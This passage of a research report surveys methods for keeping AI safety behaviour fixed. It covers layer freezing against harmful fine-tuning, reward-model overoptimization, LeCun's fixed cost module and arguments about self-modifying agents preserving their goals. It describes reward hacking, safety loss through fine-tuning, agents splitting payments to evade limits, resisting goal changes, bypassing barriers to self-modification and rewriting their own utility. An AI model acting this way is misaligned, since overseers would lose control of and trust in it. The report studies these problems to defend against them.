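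Lee and colleagues then froze every layer up to about that depth and repeated the training. On Llama-3.1-8B this meant freezing 18 of 32 layers. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network, to test whether the position of the frozen layers matters or only their number. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused, as a range over three training runs. Before training, the share was 0.92 to 0.96.

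| Harmful examples in the training data | Nothing frozen | First 18 layers frozen | Last 18 layers frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| 5 of 100 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 15 of 100 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 35 of 100 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |

Freezing the located layers protected refusal well against a handful of harmful examples, and the control shows that the position of the layers mattered. When all the examples were harmful, the protection held at ten examples but collapsed by 25. With 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate ended near zero on all six models. With fewer harmful examples, freezing preserved nearly all refusals on one other model, OLMo-2-7B, and some on two more.

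The freeze only slightly reduced new learning. When 5% of the data was harmful, the model's loss on the ordinary task fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56 with the freeze, and to between 1.44 and 1.53 without it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally includes a few percent of harmful examples. But 5% of their data was only five examples, and they never trained on more than 100. If the expenses assistant learned from 10,000 corrections, 5% would be 500, so the company shouldn't treat 5% as a safe share.

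Freezing SPPFT's published layers did no better in this kind of test. Lee and colleagues froze those layers in four models and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. The models then refused only 0% to 19% of the prompts, and freezing the published layers had no clear advantage over freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere. SPPFT's original tests used ordinary data or data with a hidden trigger, so these results don't contradict its earlier success, but they limit how far it applies.

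### Harm that a count of refusals misses

Lee and colleagues measured refusal by searching for fixed phrases such as "I cannot". They also had a second model, Llama-Guard, judge whether each answer was safe, and by this measure freezing helped. On OLMo-2-13B, 89% to 95% of answers were unsafe after training with nothing frozen, compared with 23% to 63% when the located layers were frozen. The improvement on Llama-3.1-8B was much smaller, from 94%–98% to 89%–92%. The matched control showed almost none of this benefit.

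Across the six models, some answers were safe even though they contained no refusal phrase, and freezing raised the share of such answers from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a data-stealing program, one model responded that such a program is illegal and did not provide one. A company that checked only for refusal phrases would count that answer as a failure.

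### Why a located layer may not protect the behavior

Write the model as lower layers $D$ followed by upper layers $U$, with subscript 0 for the original weights and 1 for the weights after harmful training. The patching test runs

$$U_1(D_0(x))$$

and finds that the model refuses again. It seems to follow that keeping $D_0$ would keep refusal. But freezing the lower layers and repeating the training produces

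$$U_2(D_0(x))$$

where $U_2$ is what the upper layers become when they are the only part that can change. Training adjusted $U_1$ together with $D_1$, so a test of $U_1$ says little about $U_2$.

The frozen layers formed an isolated core, so their output for any text stayed the same, but the later layers learned to use that output differently. When Lee and colleagues repeated the patching test on the partly frozen Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which a clean state restored refusal had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. SPPFT's middle layers are even less protected, because changes in earlier layers can alter their input through the residual stream.

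Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding about factual knowledge. In a 2023 study, Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a test locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it.

A frozen probe gives further evidence that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. Lee and colleagues trained the probe, a simple classifier, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to the damaged models. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was between 0.750 and 0.995. Yet with its original threshold, the probe's accuracy was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 combinations, where guessing gives 0.50.

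After fine-tuning, a probe can still score harmful prompts above harmless ones but fail to flag them. Suppose two harmful prompts score 2 and 3, two harmless ones score −2 and −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the harmful prompts score −2 and −1 and the harmless ones −6 and −5, so the probe flags nothing. The company could reset the threshold using harmless prompts alone. Doing this for Llama-3.1-8B raised average accuracy on new prompts from 0.602 to 0.713, which is still too low for the probe to be the only safeguard.

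The surviving information also doesn't show that safety training survived, because probes trained on models that had never had safety training separated the same prompts almost as well. Their AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for probes trained on the safety-trained versions of those models.

### Freezing directions instead of weights

One alternative is to freeze combinations of weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, run the model on harmful prompts with safe refusals and record the inputs to each layer. They find the main directions in which those inputs vary, place them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and rewrite the layer's weights as

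$$\widetilde{W} = WU$$

The method, WSR-Tune, freezes the entries of $\widetilde{W}$ (usually 10%) to which the loss on these refusals is most sensitive, and trains the rest.

Suppose one row of a matrix has weights $(w_1, w_2)$, and harmful prompts always produce inputs in the direction (1, 1). Freezing $w_1$ alone would still let training change the row's output on those prompts through $w_2$. In the new coordinates, the developer can freeze the sum $w_1 + w_2$. Training can then add 0.1 to one weight only if it subtracts 0.1 from the other, so the output on those prompts stays the same.

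In a first test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 53.84% with nothing frozen, 33.95% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, and 18.43% with half of them frozen. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered the rate to 14.67%.

The advantage was smaller in the main experiments. After Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned math problems, attack success was 20.78% with plain fine-tuning, 9.17% with important ordinary weights frozen and 6.90% with WSR-Tune. Accuracy on the problems was 41.17%, 40.41% and 38.99%, respectively. Most of the protection came from choosing good weights to freeze, and the new coordinates lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points. Freezing 1% of the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%, so it is unclear how much of the remaining benefit comes from the frozen entries.

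Kim and colleagues also found that protecting safety neurons could leave a model less safe than plain fine-tuning did. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 55.34% of the time after RSN-Tune, compared with 9.28% after plain fine-tuning. The researchers chose learning rates separately for each method, which may explain part of the difference.

### Constraining activations and words

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* proposes CWAC (Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints), which leaves the weights trainable but restricts how they can move. It requires each update $\Delta W$ to satisfy

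$$\Delta W\, h \approx 0$$

for the inputs $h$ that harmful prompts produced in the original model. If those inputs again point in the direction (1, 1), CWAC reduces an update of (0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.1), which has no effect on them.

Changes elsewhere in the model can still alter the inputs, so CWAC adds a second constraint. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, to identify those connected with refusal. During training, a penalty keeps these features close to their original values on harmful prompts.

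PACT, the method of Wang and colleagues, constrains only the model's output. They compared a safety-trained model with its untrained base on harmful questions and found the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, among them "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens had no such effect. PACT therefore trains on

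$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{\text{safety}}$$

where the second term penalizes differences between the new model and a frozen copy of the original in how they distribute probability among those 50 tokens.

The frozen copy also becomes less likely to refuse when a training example contains a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. PACT corrects for this by mixing in the predictions the copy makes when it sees the answer so far but not the request. In a test on news classification that added PACT's components one at a time, this correction lowered attack success from 51.5% to 10.5%, more than any other component did.

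The table compares the three methods and SPPFT with plain fine-tuning. All figures are percentages. Only the first two rows use the same test.

| Method and training task | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, with method | Task accuracy, plain | Task accuracy, with method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPPFT, three harmless tasks | 52.45 | 24.52 | 85.04 | 70.25 |
| CWAC, three harmless tasks | 52.45 | 10.81 | 85.04 | 85.12 |
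| WSR-Tune, math | 20.78 | 6.90 | 41.17 | 38.99 |
| PACT, sentiment with 10% harmful data | 95.00 | 20.50 | 95.87 | 92.78 |

CWAC has the best reported result, with much less harm than SPPFT and no loss of accuracy. It also stayed fairly safe when half of the examples in a sentiment task were harmful, giving 30.78% unsafe answers compared with 82.02% for plain fine-tuning. The developer has to train the autoencoder first, on about 100 million tokens, and needs full access to the model. The tests covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and mainly explicit harmful prompts. PACT needs no autoencoder, but it lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 0.8 to 3.1 points across three tasks.

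These results show protection against particular datasets and prompts, which is weaker than protection against someone trying to remove the safeguard. Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that edits a model's weights after harmful training. It restored refusal on four models in one setup, but ordinary changes to the training weakened it on Llama-3.1-8B, and an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it. They recommend testing any such defense against an informed attacker and reporting how much harmful data makes it fail.

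The company would also have to decide which of the expenses assistant's behaviors to protect. PACT's list comes from answers to openly harmful questions, so it may not stop the assistant from paying a padded claim through a tool call. The company would need examples of claims the assistant should reject, and would have to constrain those decisions too.

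## A fixed reward or cost function inside a learning agent

An expenses assistant whose training rewarded fast payment may pay padded claims even if it still refuses to forge invoices. One response is to put the goal in a separate module, the value component, and freeze that module. The agent can then keep learning how the world works and how to get things done, while the standard for scoring outcomes stays the same.

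### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out a detailed design of this kind. It is a position paper, so it has no results from a working system. The agent makes each decision in six steps:

1. The perception module turns sensor data into an estimate of the current state of the world, $s[0]$.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states $s[1], \dots, s[T]$ that those actions would lead to.
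4. The cost module gives each state a number, higher for worse states, and adds up the numbers.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again until the plan is cheap enough.
6. The agent carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

The cost of a state has a fixed part and a learned part:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

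The terms $IC_i$ make up the *intrinsic cost*, which the developer hard-wires. For a robot they might cover physical damage or a low battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioral constraints. The terms $TC_j$ make up the *critic*, a trained predictor of future intrinsic cost, which spares the agent from simulating the distant future. The agent stores past states with the intrinsic costs that followed them and trains the critic to minimize

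$$\| IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \|^2$$

so that the state at time $\tau$ predicts the cost at a later time $\tau+\delta$. If slow decisions usually end in angry appeals, the critic learns to assign a high cost to a claim that has waited three weeks, before any appeal arrives.

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must be closed to both learning and outside modification to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". LeCun also considers an objective more robust than a programmed behavior, because the agent can look for another way to satisfy the objective when conditions change.

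### What can still change around a fixed cost

Suppose the expenses assistant has two intrinsic costs, the risk of paying an invalid claim (weight 10) and the delay in days (weight 1). Paying a particular claim immediately carries a 30% risk and no delay, so it costs 10 × 0.3 = 3. Asking for a missing receipt first lowers the risk to 2% but takes two days, so it costs 10 × 0.02 + 1 × 2 = 2.2, and the assistant asks. If the weight on risk drops to 5, paying immediately costs 1.5 and asking first costs 2.1, so the assistant pays without asking.

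LeCun's design allows this kind of change because a module called the *configurator* sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task. LeCun warns that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any safety guardrail terms. He suggests that it only reweight the terms of that cost. But in the example, reweighting alone reversed the decision. A developer who wants a fixed goal has to fix the weights too, or at least limit their range.

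A change in the world model can also reverse the decision. If retraining lowers the model's estimate of the risk from 30% to 10%, the cost of paying at once falls to 1 under the original weights, and the agent chooses a plan it used to reject, even though the cost function is the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on which estimate was right.

LeCun also allows gradients of the cost to train the world model and perception. This could cause serious failures, since training can lower the predicted cost by making perception miss forgeries. Blocking those gradients, as Physical Intelligence did to protect a robot's vision-language model, would remove this training pressure.

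Planning is slow, so the agent can also train a fast policy to copy the actions that planning selected. The policy then acts directly on the perceived state, without running the world model or the frozen cost module. An error in the policy can therefore cause a mistaken call to the payment tool that the cost module never scores.

### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the harder problem is what to put in the fixed module. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that some of LeCun's suggested costs work against human control. An agent that avoids a low battery, for example, has a reason to make sure that nobody can stop it from recharging. (It may also have a reason to protect or alter its own goal, a separate question.)

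LeCun also suggests social costs, such as finding human pain unpleasant, but doesn't explain how to compute them. Byrnes fills in a plausible method. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy or whether someone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The developer freezes this network and puts it in the intrinsic cost.

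The frozen network will have to score situations unlike any the raters saw. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, and they praise it for continuing. The network might score this very highly because the people look happy and grateful. Byrnes claims only that the design gives no strong reason to expect an agent wouldn't do this, not that it necessarily would.

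Ordinary testing may miss such errors because the planner searches for plans with low cost, and so tends to find bad plans whose cost is underestimated. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts making its own, and discovers that certain image textures produce abnormally good scores. The agent's search finds inputs on which the frozen network is wrong, even though the network never changes.

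The critic has a similar weakness. It learns from states the agent has already experienced, but the planner uses it to judge untried plans. If the agent can invent new technology, those plans may be very different from anything in its experience. Freezing the intrinsic cost doesn't help, because the critic can predict even a perfectly correct intrinsic cost badly. Further training corrects the critic only after the agent has tried the plan.

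Byrnes considers a penalty for unfamiliar plans promising but unfinished, because the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things. Humans are sometimes kind, which suggests that a suitable intrinsic cost exists, but Byrnes calls this argument decent rather than strong.

### Translating a goal into a new world model

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the input to LeCun's intrinsic cost is the agent's internal representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the scorer generalize somewhat less badly but would create other problems. People would have to rate internal states that they can't interpret, and the representations would keep changing as the world model learns, even though the cost computed from them is supposed to stay fixed.

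An agent's fixed goal can have the same problem as the frozen judge that approved a fake receipt after the company retrained its encoder. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a more general version. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. If its goal refers to those states and it adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent built on classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to the old atoms.

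De Blanc's approach is to translate each new state into old ones. Let $\phi(s_0 \mid s_1)$ be the probability that new state $s_1$ corresponds to old state $s_0$. The utility of a new state is then

$$U_1(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\, U_0(s_0)$$

The old utility function $U_0$ stays the same, and the result depends on how good $\phi$ is. De Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's observations and the effects of actions as accurately as possible.

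In De Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see when it is at either end, but the middle squares look the same. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search, started from ten random points, produced the translation below. The last column applies the same translation to a goal De Blanc did not use, standing on the second square from the left.

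| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end carries over exactly, because the agent's sensors uniquely identify that square in both models. The other goal becomes less precise, so the agent now gets half credit for standing on square 3, a score no designer chose.

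De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also shows that, with a fixed cost function in a learning agent, someone would have to supply a new $\phi$ after every update to the representations, so the goal would be only as stable as the translation. A developer could instead give the cost module its own frozen encoder. But the planner has to score imagined futures as well as camera images, so the world model would have to express its predictions in that encoder's representation, and the goal could not include anything the encoder can't represent.

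Another option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, whose format stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it that the agent may try to manipulate.

### Leventov's replies

In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Roman Leventov argued that immutability is a matter of degree, since a fixed module still learns very slowly as engineers change it between versions. The other modules could learn slowly too, so that the critic, interpretability tools and people's understanding can keep up with the world model. Leventov suggested that the world model's high-level concepts might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. This would answer the objection about changing representations, but it would give up much of the intended benefit of continual learning.

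Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, also proposed changes to LeCun's architecture, whose hierarchical world model is called H-JEPA. An "Altruism Controller" would record how much social costs and self-interested costs usually contribute to plans in each context. For example, saving battery power might reasonably dominate the plan for an arm movement but not the plan for a whole day. If self-interested costs contributed unusually strongly to a plan, the controller would trigger planning at a higher level or reconfigure the actor. Additional parts of the critic would check whether plans meet human standards in fields such as ethics, physics and psychology.

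Leventov concedes that the controller could fail, that people disagree about those standards, and that an agent able to tamper with itself could also rewrite its "immutable" cost. Byrnes replied that the proposal was too vague to turn into code, even if only one person's opinions counted. The controller measures which costs drive a plan, so it would not detect a plan that exploits an error in the social scorer, because that plan would look unusually altruistic.

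### Optimizing a language model against a frozen reward model

Researchers can test part of this dispute with language models. A *reward model* scores answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, usually with the formula

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}}$$

so that a larger difference in the scores $r$ means a more confident prediction. They then typically freeze the reward model and train the language model, called the *policy*, to get high scores. There is no separate world model or planner, but training still searches for outputs that the frozen scorer rates highly.

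In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long optimizing a policy against a fixed reward model keeps improving its answers. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the answers.

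They tried two kinds of optimization. *Best-of-n* sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

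where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Setting the derivative of the RL formula to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, true quality peaks at about 1.36 when $d \approx 2.7$. By $d \approx 7.4$ it has fallen back to its starting value, even though the frozen reward model's score has kept rising.

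Random errors in the scorer can't easily explain that fall. If the errors are normally distributed, independent of true quality and as variable as true quality, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so true quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that have moved outside the reward model's training data, which is Byrnes's first problem. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they stayed useful for longer.

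A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion, but the researchers compared only these two sizes. They thought both policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve true quality at a given distance from the original model. *Controllable AI* (2026) also distinguishes limiting drift from repairing the reward. A penalty can stop the policy from drifting far enough to do much damage, but it doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

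Overoptimization can happen even without a separate scorer. Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in RL fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. A limited, fixed set of human judgments seems to be enough to cause overoptimization.

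Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement such a set can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$, and a million support $4.5\sigma$. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third.

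The limit applies to any way of learning from those comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a square-root-logarithmic curve of this kind explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Moving the policy further than the data supports brings no benefit and risks making it worse. But the proof assumes that the choice of which answers to compare doesn't depend on how good they are, so it doesn't cover a developer who optimizes the policy and then collects new comparisons of its latest answers.

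### Refreshing the reward model

Gao and colleagues calculated what such refreshing might achieve. If the developer replaces the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals, and each new one is as good near the current policy as the first was near the original, the score becomes

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Under these assumptions, four rounds move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. Refreshing doesn't remove the loss caused by random errors, which is part of $\alpha$.

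The gains are smaller in practice. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, again with a large reward model in place of human raters. After one round, true quality collapsed below its starting level at high KL divergence. After four rounds it stayed positive, but most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

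Resetting the policy to its original weights at the start of each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue from its previous weights, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. This is a concern for continual learning systems that never reset. However, these runs continued well past peak performance, and the researchers recommend stopping early when the policy carries over.

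Refreshing the reward model may also replace old errors with new ones. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model on counseling and story writing. With a frozen reward model, reward scores kept rising while performance on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. About 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

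The researchers then built 15,000 new comparisons that penalized the counseling habits they had found and added them to the roughly 30,000 original ones. The retrained reward model's test accuracy barely changed (78.6%, compared with 78.5% before). A new policy still exploited it, mostly in different ways. This supports Byrnes's view that patching individual errors isn't enough, at least when the search can easily find others.

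Their own method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model fixed and adds penalties that change during training:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{score from the reward model} - 0.5\,n$$

A judge model checks the answer against a running list of bad habits, and $n$ is the number it finds. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and can add one to the list. Habits that no longer appear come off the list. The table gives benchmark scores at the best point in training and near the end.

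| Task | Frozen reward model, best | Frozen reward model, end | With changing penalties, best | With changing penalties, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counseling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The changing penalties delayed and reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. They also work only after a habit has appeared often enough for the second model to detect it, so they would be too late to prevent a single disastrous action. But people can read the penalties, so a developer can inspect each change to the goal, which is much harder with a retrained network.

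A reward model that reads internal representations may need updating even sooner. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator that quickly exploited a fixed reward model of this kind, until the video collapsed. The paper proposes continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current output.

### Fixed or updated

An updated scorer can drift too. If the company retrains the assistant's reward model on how employees react to decisions, the model may start to reward giving in to disputes, and the assistant will learn to give in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared shortcuts, and concludes that preference data from people outside the loop is essential. Updating the scorer from the system's own judgments therefore removes the protection of a fixed goal without reliably correcting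 the scorer's errors.

A fixed scorer also becomes outdated when the right answer changes, for example when the company raises its hotel limit. *Controllable AI* cites work that handles changing preferences by giving old comparisons less weight. Wolf and colleagues found that a developer should keep all the old data, but the preferences in their experiments never changed. The company should keep old comparisons when correcting the scorer's mistakes and give them less weight when its policy has changed.

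On this evidence, the company should keep the reward model fixed during each round of training and replace it between rounds with one trained on finance staff's new judgments of the assistant's latest decisions. It should also limit how much the assistant can change in each round, and stop training when a separate measure of quality begins to fall, regardless of the reward model's score.

Exact rules are better candidates for a permanent freeze. A €500 payment limit needs no learned scorer because ordinary code can read the amount from the payment request, so the limit's meaning doesn't shift when the assistant's representations change. But the rule still has to cover what the company cares about. If the limit applies to each payment separately, the planner can settle a €900 claim with two payments of €450.

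## Whether a self-modifying agent would preserve its own goal

An assistant can split a payment to get around a limit, but an agent with access to its own code could delete the limit, or replace a fixed cost function like the one in LeCun's design. According to a well-known argument, such an agent would keep its goal, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If the argument is right, a capable agent would in effect freeze its own value component, and the developer's problem would be how to change that component later.

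### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite every part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function $u$, which is typically the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

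$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the old one and go on searching})$$

When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The value of continuing to search already includes any better rewrite the search might find later, so the proof means that switching now is better than waiting. The value of switching includes the effects of all later rewrites the new program might make, so Schmidhuber sees no need for another layer to check those rewrites.

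No part of the machine is permanently frozen. It can even change its goal function $u$, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one.

This requirement may force the machine to ignore real improvements, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system of the relevant kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove with the time and memory it has. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no program can correctly certify improvements for every agent and every proposed change.

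Proofs remain possible in particular cases, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible downside. But the expenses assistant could prove that a new workflow would let through fewer padded claims only if it had axioms about how employees behave. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent, tests its rewrites on benchmarks instead of proving that they help.

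A proof also protects only what $u$ measures. Schmidhuber points out that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, extended the idea to almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system, with or without proofs. The argument has five premises:

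1. The agent chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring them against its goal.
2. Changing its goal, or letting someone else change it, is one of the options it can evaluate.
3. It predicts that after the change it would act on the new goal.
4. It scores that future with its present goal.
5. Acting on a different goal usually achieves less of the present one.

A change to the agent's goal usually scores worse than no change, so the agent rejects it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. An agent resists manipulation for the same reason. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an arsonist trying to give a book-loving agent the goal of burning books.

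Omohundro describes three exceptions, in which an agent might change its own utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for having a stored utility of zero. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to others, because a credible threat to retaliate deters attacks.

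In the talk, Omohundro also expects a powerful agent to treat a developer's barriers to self-modification as problems to solve if changing itself would serve its goal. It could leave its own code untouched and build a second agent, or add an editable layer of software. The original code would still be frozen, but it would no longer determine what the system does, much as a planner can bypass a frozen judge.

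### Three ways to value a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates value.

In their model, the agent acts at each time step $t$ and the environment responds with an observation. Each action has two parts,

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\, u_{t+1})$$

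where $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world, such as paying a claim, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. Leaving the goal alone means choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next *policy* $\pi_{t+1}$, the rule that selects its actions, instead of its next utility function.

Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step into the future, so an agent's total utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent can modify itself in any way at any time, and its belief assigns a probability to every possible observation. Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment and the utility functions depend only on the agent's actions in the world, not on its self-modifications. They measure the agent's performance by its original utility function.

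Let $h$ be the history after an action, including the environment's response. The three kinds of agent value the action as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\big] \\
Q_{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h)\big] \\
Q_{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h) + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Each agent calculates $V$, the value of everything that follows, differently. The *hedonistic* agent scores each moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. The *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function throughout and predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in control. The *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function throughout, but predicts that the modified policy will choose the later actions.

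Suppose the expenses assistant's utility is the share of claims it decides correctly each day, currently 90%, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. It can keep this goal or install a function that scores every day as 1, whatever happens. After installing that function, the assistant would have no reason to check receipts, and from the second day it would decide only 50% of claims correctly.

Keeping the goal is worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$ to all three agents. The hedonistic agent values the new function at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The ignorant agent expects to go on deciding 90% of claims correctly, so it still gets 9. The realistic agent counts one good day followed by bad ones:

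$$0.9 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.5}{1-0.9} = 5.4$$

| Agent | Keep the goal | Install the new goal | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | Install |
| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | Either |
| Realistic | 9 | 5.4 | Keep |

If installing the new goal also raised first-day accuracy to 91%, the ignorant agent would install it for a gain of 0.01.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent, always installing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy, because it achieves the maximum value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their example is a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to change its own utility function. Afterwards, it might try only to survive and keep its perfect score, or it might be indifferent to being shut down.

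The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no reason to seek out or avoid a harmful modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

The theorem about the realistic agent supports Omohundro. If the agent's first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal, every policy $\pi_t$ that it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original goal:

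$$Q_{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

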